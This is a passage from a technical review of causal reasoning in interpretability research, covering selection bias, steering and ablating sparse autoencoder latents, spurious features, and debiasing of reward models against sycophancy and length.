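*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the same error in models that choose their own actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates it with a game in which the player has to open the box that contains a prize. Suppose a model learns from recordings of players who know where the prize is, so that a player's choice is good evidence of its location. When the model chooses a box without information about the location, its choice is no evidence, but the model still predicts that the box contains the prize. Steering has the same effect because it sets A whether or not the shared cause C is present,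 and the later layers respond as if C were present.

### When the context reveals the shared cause

This argument assumes that A is the model's only clue about B. According to both works, the error disappears when the model can observe the shared cause. In the running example's fork, B has a 50% chance of appearing in documents with C and never appears in the others, whether or not A is present. A model that can detect C from the rest of the text therefore needs no link from A to B.

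An imperfect cue helps much less. Suppose the text contains a cue that appears in 90% of documents with C and 10% of documents without C. The table gives the best predictions of B.

| What the rest of the text reveals | A absent | A present |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about C | 12.5% | 50% |
| The cue is present | 37.5% | 50% |
| The cue is absent | 1.8% | 50% |
| C is certainly present | 50% | 50% |
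| C is certainly absent | 0% | never occurs in training |

Steering A on adds only 12.5 percentage points when the cue is present, but 48 when it is absent. The effect is larger without the cue because A never occurs without C, so A outweighs the cue. Averaging over all documents would hide this difference, so a researcher should report steering effects separately for each context.

McMilin's pronoun test shows the same dependence on context in a real model, since the date hardly mattered once the sentence specified the gender. For the same reason, a network that can detect B directly in its input gains little from using A. A learned link between A and B is most likely to matter when the network has to predict B or when the evidence for B is ambiguous.

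If steering A raises B, the result fits all three histories. If steering A does nothing although the network predicts B well, that is evidence against A being a direct cause of B and against a filter that depended only on A and B, because a network trained on either history would need A to make its best predictions. A shared cause, or a step between A and B, would explain the result if the network can detect it. A more elaborate filter could also explain it, by producing data in which C makes A irrelevant. This reasoning holds only if the intervention changed A, which isn't guaranteed, since Bal found SAE latents that matched a feature's direction but never fired for it.

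### Interventions on a selected sample

Researchers usually run experiments on a sample that has already been selected. A drug trial enrols people who are already ill, and a steering experiment uses prompts that a researcher has already chosen. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) shows that standard methods for learning causal graphs from experiments can fail on such samples.

One example is a trial of a treatment that lowers blood glucose in Alzheimer's patients. In the general population, blood glucose and hearing ability are independent, and each is equally likely to have any value from 1 to 2. Both contribute to the disease, and only people whose values sum to at least 3 enter the trial. Patients with lower glucose therefore tend to have higher hearing ability. The treatment lowers each patient's glucose by 0.5 and has no effect on hearing.

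The obvious causal graph is a collider with the treatment attached, treatment → glucose → selection ← hearing. With selection held fixed, this graph implies that the treatment changes the overall distribution of hearing, but doesn't change the distribution of hearing among patients with a given glucose level. The trial shows the opposite on both counts. Overall, hearing stays the same. Among patients with a glucose level of 1.25, hearing ranges from 1.75 to 2 without treatment. Treated patients at that level started at 1.75, so their hearing ranges from 1.25 to 2. (The paper gives 1.5 as the lower limit, but its own selection rule implies 1.25.)

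A different graph does fit the results, treatment → glucose ← hearing, so a standard algorithm would wrongly infer that hearing causes blood glucose. The running example's filtered documents lead to the same mistake. Adding A to all of them leaves B's overall rate at 20% but lowers its rate among documents with A from 50% to 20%. An algorithm that ignores selection and hidden causes would therefore infer that B causes A.

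The graph fails because it places the intervention before selection, but the patients' original glucose levels determined who took part in the trial. The paper solves this by giving each variable that the intervention affects two copies, one for its value before the intervention and one for after. The copies share the same random noise, and selection depends only on the earlier values. An algorithm based on the resulting graph can recover causal relations and selection, except where several graphs fit the data equally well.

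A second example is closer to interpretability research. Shrubs attract birds, and birds eat pests. An ecologist selects only fields with many pests, plants more shrubs in them, and then finds that among fields with the same number of birds, those with more shrubs have fewer pests. Shrubs reduce pests only by attracting birds, but the selection makes them seem to have a direct effect too. A field with many shrubs and only an average number of birds must be unattractive to birds in some other way. It would have had many pests before the planting even if conditions for pests were ordinary, so it is less likely to have the unusually good conditions for pests that got other fields into the study.

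An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by collecting the prompts on which B fires most strongly, amplifying A, and comparing prompts on which an intermediate feature M has the same value. Unlike an ecologist, the researcher can avoid it by running each prompt twice, with and without the change to A. The difference in B between the two runs is the effect of the change on that prompt. The choice of prompts then determines only which effects are averaged. The researcher can also hold M fixed by overwriting it instead of searching for prompts on which it matches.

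### Why activations don't fix the effect of an intervention

Researchers often select SAE latents by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, then intervene on those latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activations and outputs alone generally don't determine what such an intervention will do.

Suppose two prompts have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the network's outputs are 0 and 1. The function "first coordinate plus t times the second" fits both prompts for any value of t. Steering by one unit along the second coordinate changes the output by t, so the two prompts don't determine the effect of this edit. More prompts help only if their activations differ in the direction of the edit. In Guo and colleagues' tests, nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the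 observed prompts differed, partly because the tests compared at most eleven prompts at a time. A larger sample might cover more of the edit.

A researcher with access to the network can measure the missing information from its gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues define an intervention's attribution as the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient. They compare this with the prediction of a linear probe, a regression of the output on an SAE latent's activity. The gap has exactly three parts:

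probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

- The Stein residual arises when the output depends on the activations along a curve. Suppose the output has levelled off at a low value on some prompts and at a high value on others. The probe fits the slope between the two levels, but a small edit on any of the prompts does almost nothing.
- The omitted-variable term arises when the feature that the probe uses moves together with others that the edit leaves alone. If two features always have the same value and the network uses only the second, a probe on the first predicts a full effect, but steering the first has none.
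- The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit varies along with the network's sensitivity. Suppose an SAE latent fires with strength 1 on a tenth of prompts, and the output is sensitive to it only on those prompts, with a gradient of 1. Ablating it changes the output by −0.1 on average, but multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives −0.01.

The omitted-variable term matters most for correlated features. It is the error from treating a correlation due to a shared cause as a direct effect.

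Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple addition, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For SAE latents chosen by FDFI, a feature-importance method that tries to allow for dependence between features, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. Small steering experiments gave results close to the attribution. The next table compares predictions for ablating one SAE latent at a time, with errors in standard deviations of the log-probability.

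| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign results look worse than guessing because the probe read only the last token of each prompt. If an SAE latent fired only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as the wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely had this problem, but their predicted sign still differed from the sign of the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

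In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the SAE latent that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times larger. The gradient predicted both changes well. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

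Gradients describe small changes, so they can mispredict the effects of large ones. When the steering strength was five times an SAE latent's largest observed activation, the gradient-based prediction was wrong by more than half its size for most of the latents tested. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) found that gradient-based estimates closely tracked the measured effects of changing a transformer's inputs, though they agreed better on linear data than on nonlinear data.

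### Choosing SAE latents to steer

Correlation can still help find candidates. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects the SAE latents whose activity while the model writes its answer correlates most strongly with success, then tests them by steering. Steering Gemma 2 2B with one latent per layer raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 47% to 74%, while using only the most strongly correlated latent left the rate unchanged. Steering with one latent per layer also raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%, but lowered its average score on school mathematics problems from 54% to 40%, with very large differences between runs on the mathematics problems.

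The researchers also tried keeping only the SAE latents that improved results when steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 latents passed this test for refusing harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The reliability of correlation therefore depends heavily on the task. Even a latent that passes may not do what its correlation suggests. Many of the latents selected for multiple-choice benchmarks were related to structured output, so part of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better knowledge.

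Selecting latents by their effect on the output is more direct. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, an SAE latent gets a high output score if amplifying it makes the words associated with its direction more likely. A latent that fired on "primary" scored near zero, and steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school". A latent associated with "hair" scored high, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair. On AxBench, a test of steering methods, excluding latents with low output scores raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 for a later layer.

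How often an SAE latent fires does not reliably predict its effect. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), the latents that mattered causally tended to fire more often in top-k SAEs but less often in the three other SAE types tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting only the latents with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal, because others with similar directions often steered about as well.

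### Side effects on correlated features

If steering A also changes B, the network may have a link from A to B, or the two directions may just overlap. Suppose A has direction (1, 0) and a later layer reads B along (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of A then raises the reading for B by 0.6, even though the network never computes B from A. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) analyses this effect and finds that features with aligned directions are harder to change separately. Features that fire together can end up with similar directions, as in the small text models described earlier, so correlated features are especially likely to give this false sign of a link. A researcher can check for overlap by measuring B in the steered layer, before any further computation.

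Overlap between steering directions explains only a small part of the side effects of steering in language models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or refusal, at five strengths per behaviour. Another language model scored every answer for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

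The side effects of steering often depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Correlation and cosine similarity could not predict this difference because both measures are symmetric. These results concern behaviours rather than single features, and some effects may occur because the steered text becomes part of the model's input as it continues.

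The pattern of side effects also differed from the pattern in ordinary text. A single contrast, between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects, while the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained at most 10%. So which behaviours vary together in normal use is a poor predictor of which will change together under steering.

Ong and colleagues could still predict some side effects without steering. They used unsteered answers to fit a linear map from the layer they would steer to a later layer, and used probes to detect each behaviour at the later layer. For the largest predicted effects, this method predicted the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' proof, because assuming that the map is linear adds information that isn't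 in the observations.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests co-activation more directly. Duan steered 300 SAE latents in each of four language models and measured how many latents in a later layer changed. Statistics collected before steering, including each steered latent's direction and co-activation, helped predict that number. The best predictors differed between models, and co-activation was not the strongest in any of them. The study predicts how many latents will change rather than which ones, so it doesn't show whether latents that fire together are more likely to affect each other.

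### Links between features in a circuit

A circuit is a set of features in different layers together with the effects that earlier ones have on later ones. To test for one of these effects, a researcher can ablate feature A in an early layer and measure the change in feature B in a later one. Repeating the test with an intermediate feature M held at its original value shows how much of the effect passes through M. If an earlier feature C produces both A and B, ablating C should change both, while ablating A should leave B unchanged.

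*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares links of this kind with co-activation, in networks trained on data from individual cells. Between 91% and 95% of the later features that responded to interventions also appeared in a separate co-activation graph. But the researchers chose the earlier features differently for each graph, and the two sets didn't overlap, so no pair of features was tested both ways. If some later features respond to almost everything, they would appear in both graphs even if co-activation were a poor guide to individual links. The interventions also gave the direction, size and sign of each effect, which co-activation can't provide.

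A network may use a feature even if ablating it has no effect, because another feature may do the same job. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied SAE latents that fire on a single word. Ablating them significantly lowered the network's score for that word in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of SAE. With one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time. The effect of ablation depended more on the family of SAE than on the size of the model, so finding no effect could reflect the choice of SAE.

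A feature's effect on the output also varies with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that ablating the same SAE latent on different prompts seldom changed the output in a consistent direction. The effects were especially inconsistent for latents involved in copying or following rules from the prompt, because the right output depends on what the prompt contains. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when the effects on individual prompts are strong, because they cancel out.

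### States that training never contained

Steering A alone can put the network into a state that no natural input produces. In the running example's fork, A never occurs without C. If the network detects C perfectly, training does not favor any particular response to A without C. The network might assign B any probability from 0% to 50%, and the result would not show how it processes ordinary documents.

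Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are common. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers also found that three widely used methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, moved real networks' activations away from their natural distribution.

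Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers don't use the unusual part of the activation, so it can't affect the output. Other shifts activate a hidden pathway that natural inputs never use. In the fork, a network might normally predict B from C but also contain a unit that responds only when A is present without C, and that promotes B. Steering A would then raise B, which would seem to confirm a link that the network doesn't use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a training penalty that kept the edited activations close to natural ones, though they present this as a first step.

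Separating strongly correlated features requires combinations that rarely occur, so experiments can't entirely avoid unnatural states. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give an example in which "walk" appears only as a plural verb and "goes" only as a singular one. Erasing the part of the activations that encodes number still leaves number fully predictable from the choice of verb, because the context influences both. To separate the two, they combine the number part from one context with the rest of the activations from another, though the result may never occur naturally. This let them control whether two language models wrote singular or plural verbs, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

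The running example allows a safer test. Half of the documents with C already contain A, so turning A on in the other half creates a state that often occurs naturally. If B stays at 50%, the network isn't using A to predict B in those documents. The test requires a good candidate for C, and if A almost always accompanied C, there would be few documents with C but not A to use for comparison.

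## Spurious features and how to correct them

A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but a network should not rely on it in deployment. Steering and ablation can show that a network uses such a feature, but not why the feature and the label were correlated. The choice of correction depends on the reason for the correlation, because a method that removes an artefact of filtering in one dataset can destroy real information in another.

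### What makes a feature spurious

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two uses of the word "spurious" in research on language data. Some researchers call any correlation between a single input feature and the label spurious, because they think a dataset is too easy if single features reveal the answer. Others follow causal research and call a correlation spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. The word "not" in a film review is spurious only in the first sense, because it changes what the review means.

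Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these cases with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

In a movie review, a director's name such as "Spielberg" has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency for the sentiment label. Replacing it with another name leaves a positive review positive, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, and a model that ignored it would misread many sentences. Joshi and colleagues count both features as spurious because neither is sufficient for the label. They argue that most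 of the spurious features studied in language tasks have a high probability of necessity, as "not" does.

### Independent outright, or only given the label

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a predictor to ignore an attribute. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if its prediction for each input would have been the same had the attribute been different and everything else stayed fixed. Nobody observes these alternative inputs, so the researchers derived a pattern that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label influences the input or the reverse, and on what links the attribute to the label.

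| Direction | Link between attribute and label | Predictions must be independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Label influences text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating | confounding, selection or both | among examples with the same label |
| Text influences label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful | possibly confounding, but no selection | outright |
| Text influences label | possibly selection, but no confounding, and the link is purely spurious | among examples with the same label |

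"Purely spurious" means that once we know the attribute and the part of the text it does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. The theorem gives no pattern for cases where the text influences the label and both confounding and selection are present.

The causal graphs explain the difference. Let R be the part of the text that the attribute does not influence, which is all an invariant predictor can use. With a hidden shared cause U, the path is R → label ← U → attribute. The label is a collider, so R and the attribute are independent until we hold the label fixed. With selection, the path is R → label → S ← attribute. The dataset contains only selected examples, so S is already fixed, which makes R and the attribute dependent. Holding the label fixed blocks this path and makes them independent. If the label instead influences the text, it lies between the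 attribute and R, so holding it fixed also makes them independent.

Using the wrong condition can make a predictor less accurate. In the running example, let B be the label and A the attribute. A perfect predictor predicts B for 50% of the documents with A and 12.5% of those without, so its predictions depend on A across all documents. But they are independent of A among documents with the same label, because those documents all get the same prediction. Requiring independence across all documents would make any predictor wrong on at least 7.5% of them.

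Veitch and colleagues trained versions of BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test on clothing reviews, where the label influences the text, they marked the words "the" and "a" to create an artificial attribute correlated with the review score. With the matching penalty, changing the marks altered 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the mismatched penalty. In a test with real sentiment as the attribute, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than a model with no penalty. The experiments did not include selection in data where the text influences the label, so only the proof supports the last row of the table.

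A predictor can satisfy the right condition without being invariant, because the condition concerns whole distributions rather than individual inputs. Invariance can also be too strict a goal. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore this extra detail, even if it is useful in every setting.

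### Reweighting the running example

If a filter created the correlation, an analyst can try to undo it by weighting each kept document by one over its chance of being kept. In the running example, the filter kept one in seven of the documents with A, B or both, and all of those with neither, so the first three kinds get a weight of 7 and the last gets a weight of 1. The 100 kept documents with only A, 100 with only B, 100 with both and 700 with neither then count as 700 of each kind, and the odds ratio returns to 1.

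The same weights give the same result for the other histories, where it is wrong.

| True history | Odds ratio in the population | Odds ratio after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 1 |
| Shared cause | 7 | 1 |
| A causes B | 7 | 1 |
| Shared cause, then a filter that doubles the odds ratio | 3.5 | 1 |

A model trained on the weighted documents would give B a probability of 50% whether or not A is present. If a shared cause produced the table, B occurs in 12.5% of documents without A, so the model would predict B four times too often in most documents.

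Even when a filter is responsible, the weights have to be accurate. An analyst who mistakenly gives documents with both features a weight of 14 instead of 7 will get an odds ratio of 2. Uneven weights also make estimates noisier. The 1,000 weighted documents give only about as much precision as 509 unweighted ones. This figure comes from a standard approximation, which divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights.

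Weighting cannot help if the filter removed one kind of document entirely. If it dropped every document with both A and B, for example, the analyst has none left to weight. The blocklist filter that O'Brien and colleagues used has this effect on pairs of blocklisted terms. The analyst could fill the gap by assuming that A and B were independent before filtering, which implies 700 missing documents, but that would assume the relationship the analyst is trying to measure.

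### What selected data can reveal

Analysts often don't know how likely each document was to be kept. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) examines what analysts can recover if they know only the causal graph, including which variables influence selection. They can recover the probability of Y given X from selected data alone if and only if selection is independent of Y once X is known, which is the condition McMilin cites.

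Suppose that half of all reviews are positive for every type of product, and that a website keeps 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones. Then 80% of the reviews on the site are positive. The data would look the same if the site kept every review and its customers wrote 80% positive reviews, so no amount of data from the site can show whether reviews were removed.

The odds ratio is easier to recover. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, note that selected data give the correct odds ratio if selection depends on only one of the two variables once the other relevant variables are held fixed. In the selection formula, if the chance of being kept depends only on B, then s11 = s01 and s10 = s00, so the filter's factor is 1 and the odds ratio doesn't change. The review website's data therefore give the correct odds ratio between product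 type and sentiment, even though the share of positive reviews is wrong.

Sometimes an analyst can meet this condition by measuring one more variable. An older study overestimated the effect of oestrogen on endometrial cancer. The suspected reason was that oestrogen can cause bleeding, which leads women to see a doctor and so enter the study. In Bareinboim and Pearl's graph for this case, oestrogen affects selection only through bleeding, so comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio for the whole population.

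In the running example's selection history, A and B both influence selection directly, so the kept documents alone are not enough. Outside data can solve the problem. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl prove that if a measured variable C explains all of the selection, then

P(x, y) = Σ P(x, y | c, kept) × P(c)

where the sum runs over the values of C, and P(c) comes from unselected data. Suppose the developer's filter gives each document a score of 0 if it contains A, B or both, and 1 if it contains neither, and that a log shows a score of 0 for 75% of the raw documents. The kept documents with that score divide equally among both features, only A and only B. Each of these groups therefore made up a third of 75%, or 25%, of the raw corpus, and so did the documents with neither feature. This recovers the original independence without the filter's rates of keeping documents.

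The method requires some kept documents at every score. A filter with a hard cut-off keeps no documents below the cut-off, so a developer who wants to correct for the filter later should keep a random sample of the rejected documents.

### Does balancing the data work?

A more common repair is to balance the training data by dropping or reweighting examples until the attribute and the label are independent. In the running example, weighting documents with both features by 0.4, those with exactly one by 1.6 and those with neither by about 0.91 would do this while keeping each feature in 20% of documents. Balancing doesn't require knowing the filter, but it assumes that the attribute and the label should be independent.

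Joshi and colleagues found that balancing works much better for irrelevant features than for necessary ones. They used MNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of the second sentence, and the necessary one was high word overlap between the two sentences. They balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa large on one group and tested it on the other. Performance was similar with and without "!!". But a model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap didn't correlate with the label in its training data. This is probably because the two groups require different skills, such as recognising synonyms in one and knowing geography in the other.

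Both features also remained in the network after balancing. A simple classifier could still detect "!!" from the activations with 97.7% accuracy, down from 100%, though a measure of how easily it could do so fell from 47.6 to 10.2. For word overlap, the same measure barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Finding a spurious feature in a repaired model is therefore not evidence that the repair failed.

McMilin disagrees about irrelevant features. She argues that balancing the data cannot remove correlations that come from selection and appear when the input does not determine the answer, such as the one between dates and pronouns. Her argument is based on the theorem by Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl. The main text of her 2024 paper reports no experiment with balanced data.

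The theorem covers only what analysts can recover without outside data or further assumptions. Balancing adds an assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. In McMilin's simulation of an unspecified task, the slope is −0.80 in the selected data and 0 in the population. Reweighting the selected cases until input and answer are independent would give the correct slope of 0. The same reweighting would be badly wrong in her well-specified task, where the population slope is 1.79. So balancing can succeed when analysts already know that input and answer should be independent, but they can't learn this from the selected data.

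The two sides also studied different stages of training. Joshi and colleagues balanced a labelled dataset used to adapt a pretrained model to one task. The correlations McMilin studied come mostly from pretraining, and balancing a small dataset afterwards may leave them in place. Balancing a pretraining corpus would require labels for gender, date, place and any other attribute that might matter. McMilin considers rebalancing and retraining impractical for large models.

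Researchers could settle much of this by training the same small model on three sets of biographies: a full set, a subset with the same share of women in every decade, and a random subset of equal size. They would then measure how the predicted pronoun changes with the date in sentences that do not specify gender. If the change disappears only for the balanced subset, balancing works for this correlation. The researchers should also test places, which they had not balanced, rather than rely on one attribute. Repeating the experiment with one correlation created by a known filter and another created by a known shared cause would show whether the origin matters. Balancing would probably remove the date effect in either case, since the training data would no longer contain that correlation, but it might well leave the effect of place.

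### Ablating SAE latents

Reweighting a dataset cannot remove a spurious correlation if the data contain no counterexamples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the label perfectly in these data, so no weighting can separate gender from profession.

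Their method, SHIFT, uses human judgement instead. It finds the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy, a person inspects each one, and the researchers ablate those judged irrelevant to the task. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, they found 67 such latents and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The next table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

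| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no new labels and nearly matched training on balanced data. The SAE was important for this. When the researchers instead ablated 55 individual neurons, chosen with the help of the balanced labels, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

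Developers can use ablation without knowing whether selection or a shared cause linked gender to profession, because it removes the network's use of gender in both cases. But they have to assume that gender is irrelevant to the label. If the correlation is real and persists in deployment, ablation lowers the network's accuracy there, though developers may still want it for fairness.

Removing a necessary feature does more damage. Joshi and colleagues used a different method to erase features from RoBERTa's activations step by step. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but once they had largely erased word overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on the examples that were already hardest. The model needed word overlap in combination with other features.

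SHIFT also depends on the quality of the SAE and of the human labels. If a latent mixes gender with profession, removing it would lose useful information, and keeping it would leave some of the bias. The person judging the latents may miss such mixtures because they look at the texts that activate each latent most strongly. The experiment covered one very small model and two professions with a familiar stereotype, so it provides little evidence about how well people would recognise a less obvious spurious feature in a large model.

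### Adjusting for a text's content

SAE latents can also help researchers who study cause and effect outside the network. Suppose we want to know whether reading news on a phone makes people share more articles. An article's topic may influence both the choice of device and the decision to share, so we need to hold this shared cause fixed. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* tests whether SAE latents can stand in for the topic.

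The researchers trained an SAE with 128 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on numerical representations of the texts. They selected a small set of latents with the independence tests described earlier, then matched treated and untreated texts with similar values on those latents and compared the outcomes. The texts and topics were real, but the researchers simulated the treatment and the outcome so they would know the true effect, which was always 2. The table gives the average bias over 100 simulations and, in brackets, the share of treated texts that were matched.

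| Hidden shared cause | No adjustment | Topic model | All SAE latents | Selected SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or not | 0.153 | 0.115 (2.2%) | 0.036 (0.3%) | 0.031 (15%) |
| Religion or not | 0.087 | 0.047 (2.4%) | 0.006 (0.4%) | 0.039 (82%) |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.104 (2.1%) | 0.021 (0.3%) | 0.027 (4.8%) |
| Five overlapping subjects in EU law | 0.286 | 0.034 (21%) | 0.034 (0.3%) | 0.031 (0.4%) |

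SAE latents removed most of the bias in nearly every case, and selecting a subset of them usually kept many more texts. In the most realistic case, the EU laws, the latents did no better than an ordinary topic model and matched fewer than 1% of treated texts. Discarding the rest is a form of selection. It did no harm in these simulations because the treatment had the same effect on every text, but real effects may differ between matched and unmatched texts.

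Another popular estimator, double machine learning, fits one model for the treatment and another for the outcome. With SAE latents, it left a bias of 0.13 for the EU laws, and its confidence intervals never contained the true effect in any of the four cases. Matching on all SAE latents produced intervals that contained the true effect 91% to 95% of the time.

The procedure assumes that the text records every shared cause and was written before the treatment. If the treatment influenced the text, the latents could include a step between treatment and outcome, and holding that step fixed would hide part of a real effect. The procedure also does not correct for selection on the outcome. In the running example's selection history, let A be the treatment and B the outcome. If nothing else in the text is related to either, the analyst has nothing to adjust for and will find that B is 37.5 percentage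 points more common with A, although A has no effect on B.

### Reward models

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. It can learn to reward irrelevant features, such as length or agreement with the user. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate these features from the factors people care about.

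Ng and colleagues' method, CARD, first trains a network to compress each prompt and answer into two groups of hidden variables and reconstruct the text from them. One group is allowed to depend on a recorded spurious attribute, such as whether the answer contains a certain phrase. A penalty pushes the other group to be independent of that attribute, and the reward model then uses only this second group. They prove that the method recovers the wanted factors, up to a reversible transformation, if those factors are independent of the attribute and the attribute has a rich enough influence on everything else.

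Researchers tested CARD on two kinds of bias. For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers where the user's opinion was correct, and to 20% of the rejected answers where it was incorrect. For concept bias, they filtered shoe reviews so that positive ones were associated with colour and negative ones with size. They then weakened or reversed these links in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

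| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, but its accuracy was still not far above chance. Only part of its advantage came from separating the two groups of variables. In the shoe reviews, a reward model that used both groups reached 55%, compared with 31% for the standard model, so most of the gain came from the new representation. The separation had a clearer effect on a direct measure of concept bias, which fell from 0.42 with both groups to 0.15.

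The assumption of outright independence does not fit these training data because, after the filter, a review that mentions colour is more likely to be positive. Sentiment itself therefore depends on the spurious attribute, and CARD's penalty, applied strictly, would remove some of the information about sentiment that the reward model needs. This may be one reason for the modest accuracy. Reviewers' opinions influence what they write, so by Veitch and colleagues' theorem the appropriate condition is independence among reviews with the same sentiment. Ng and colleagues did not test a penalty of that kind. Outright independence would be appropriate if the text influenced the label and the attribute were linked to the label by a shared cause, without any selection.

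Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where nobody has recorded the spurious attribute. Their method uses preferences from several people and keeps only the factors that all of them rely on. This works if every person cares about all the wanted factors and no spurious factor influences everyone. If all of them favour longer answers, the method will treat length as a wanted factor.
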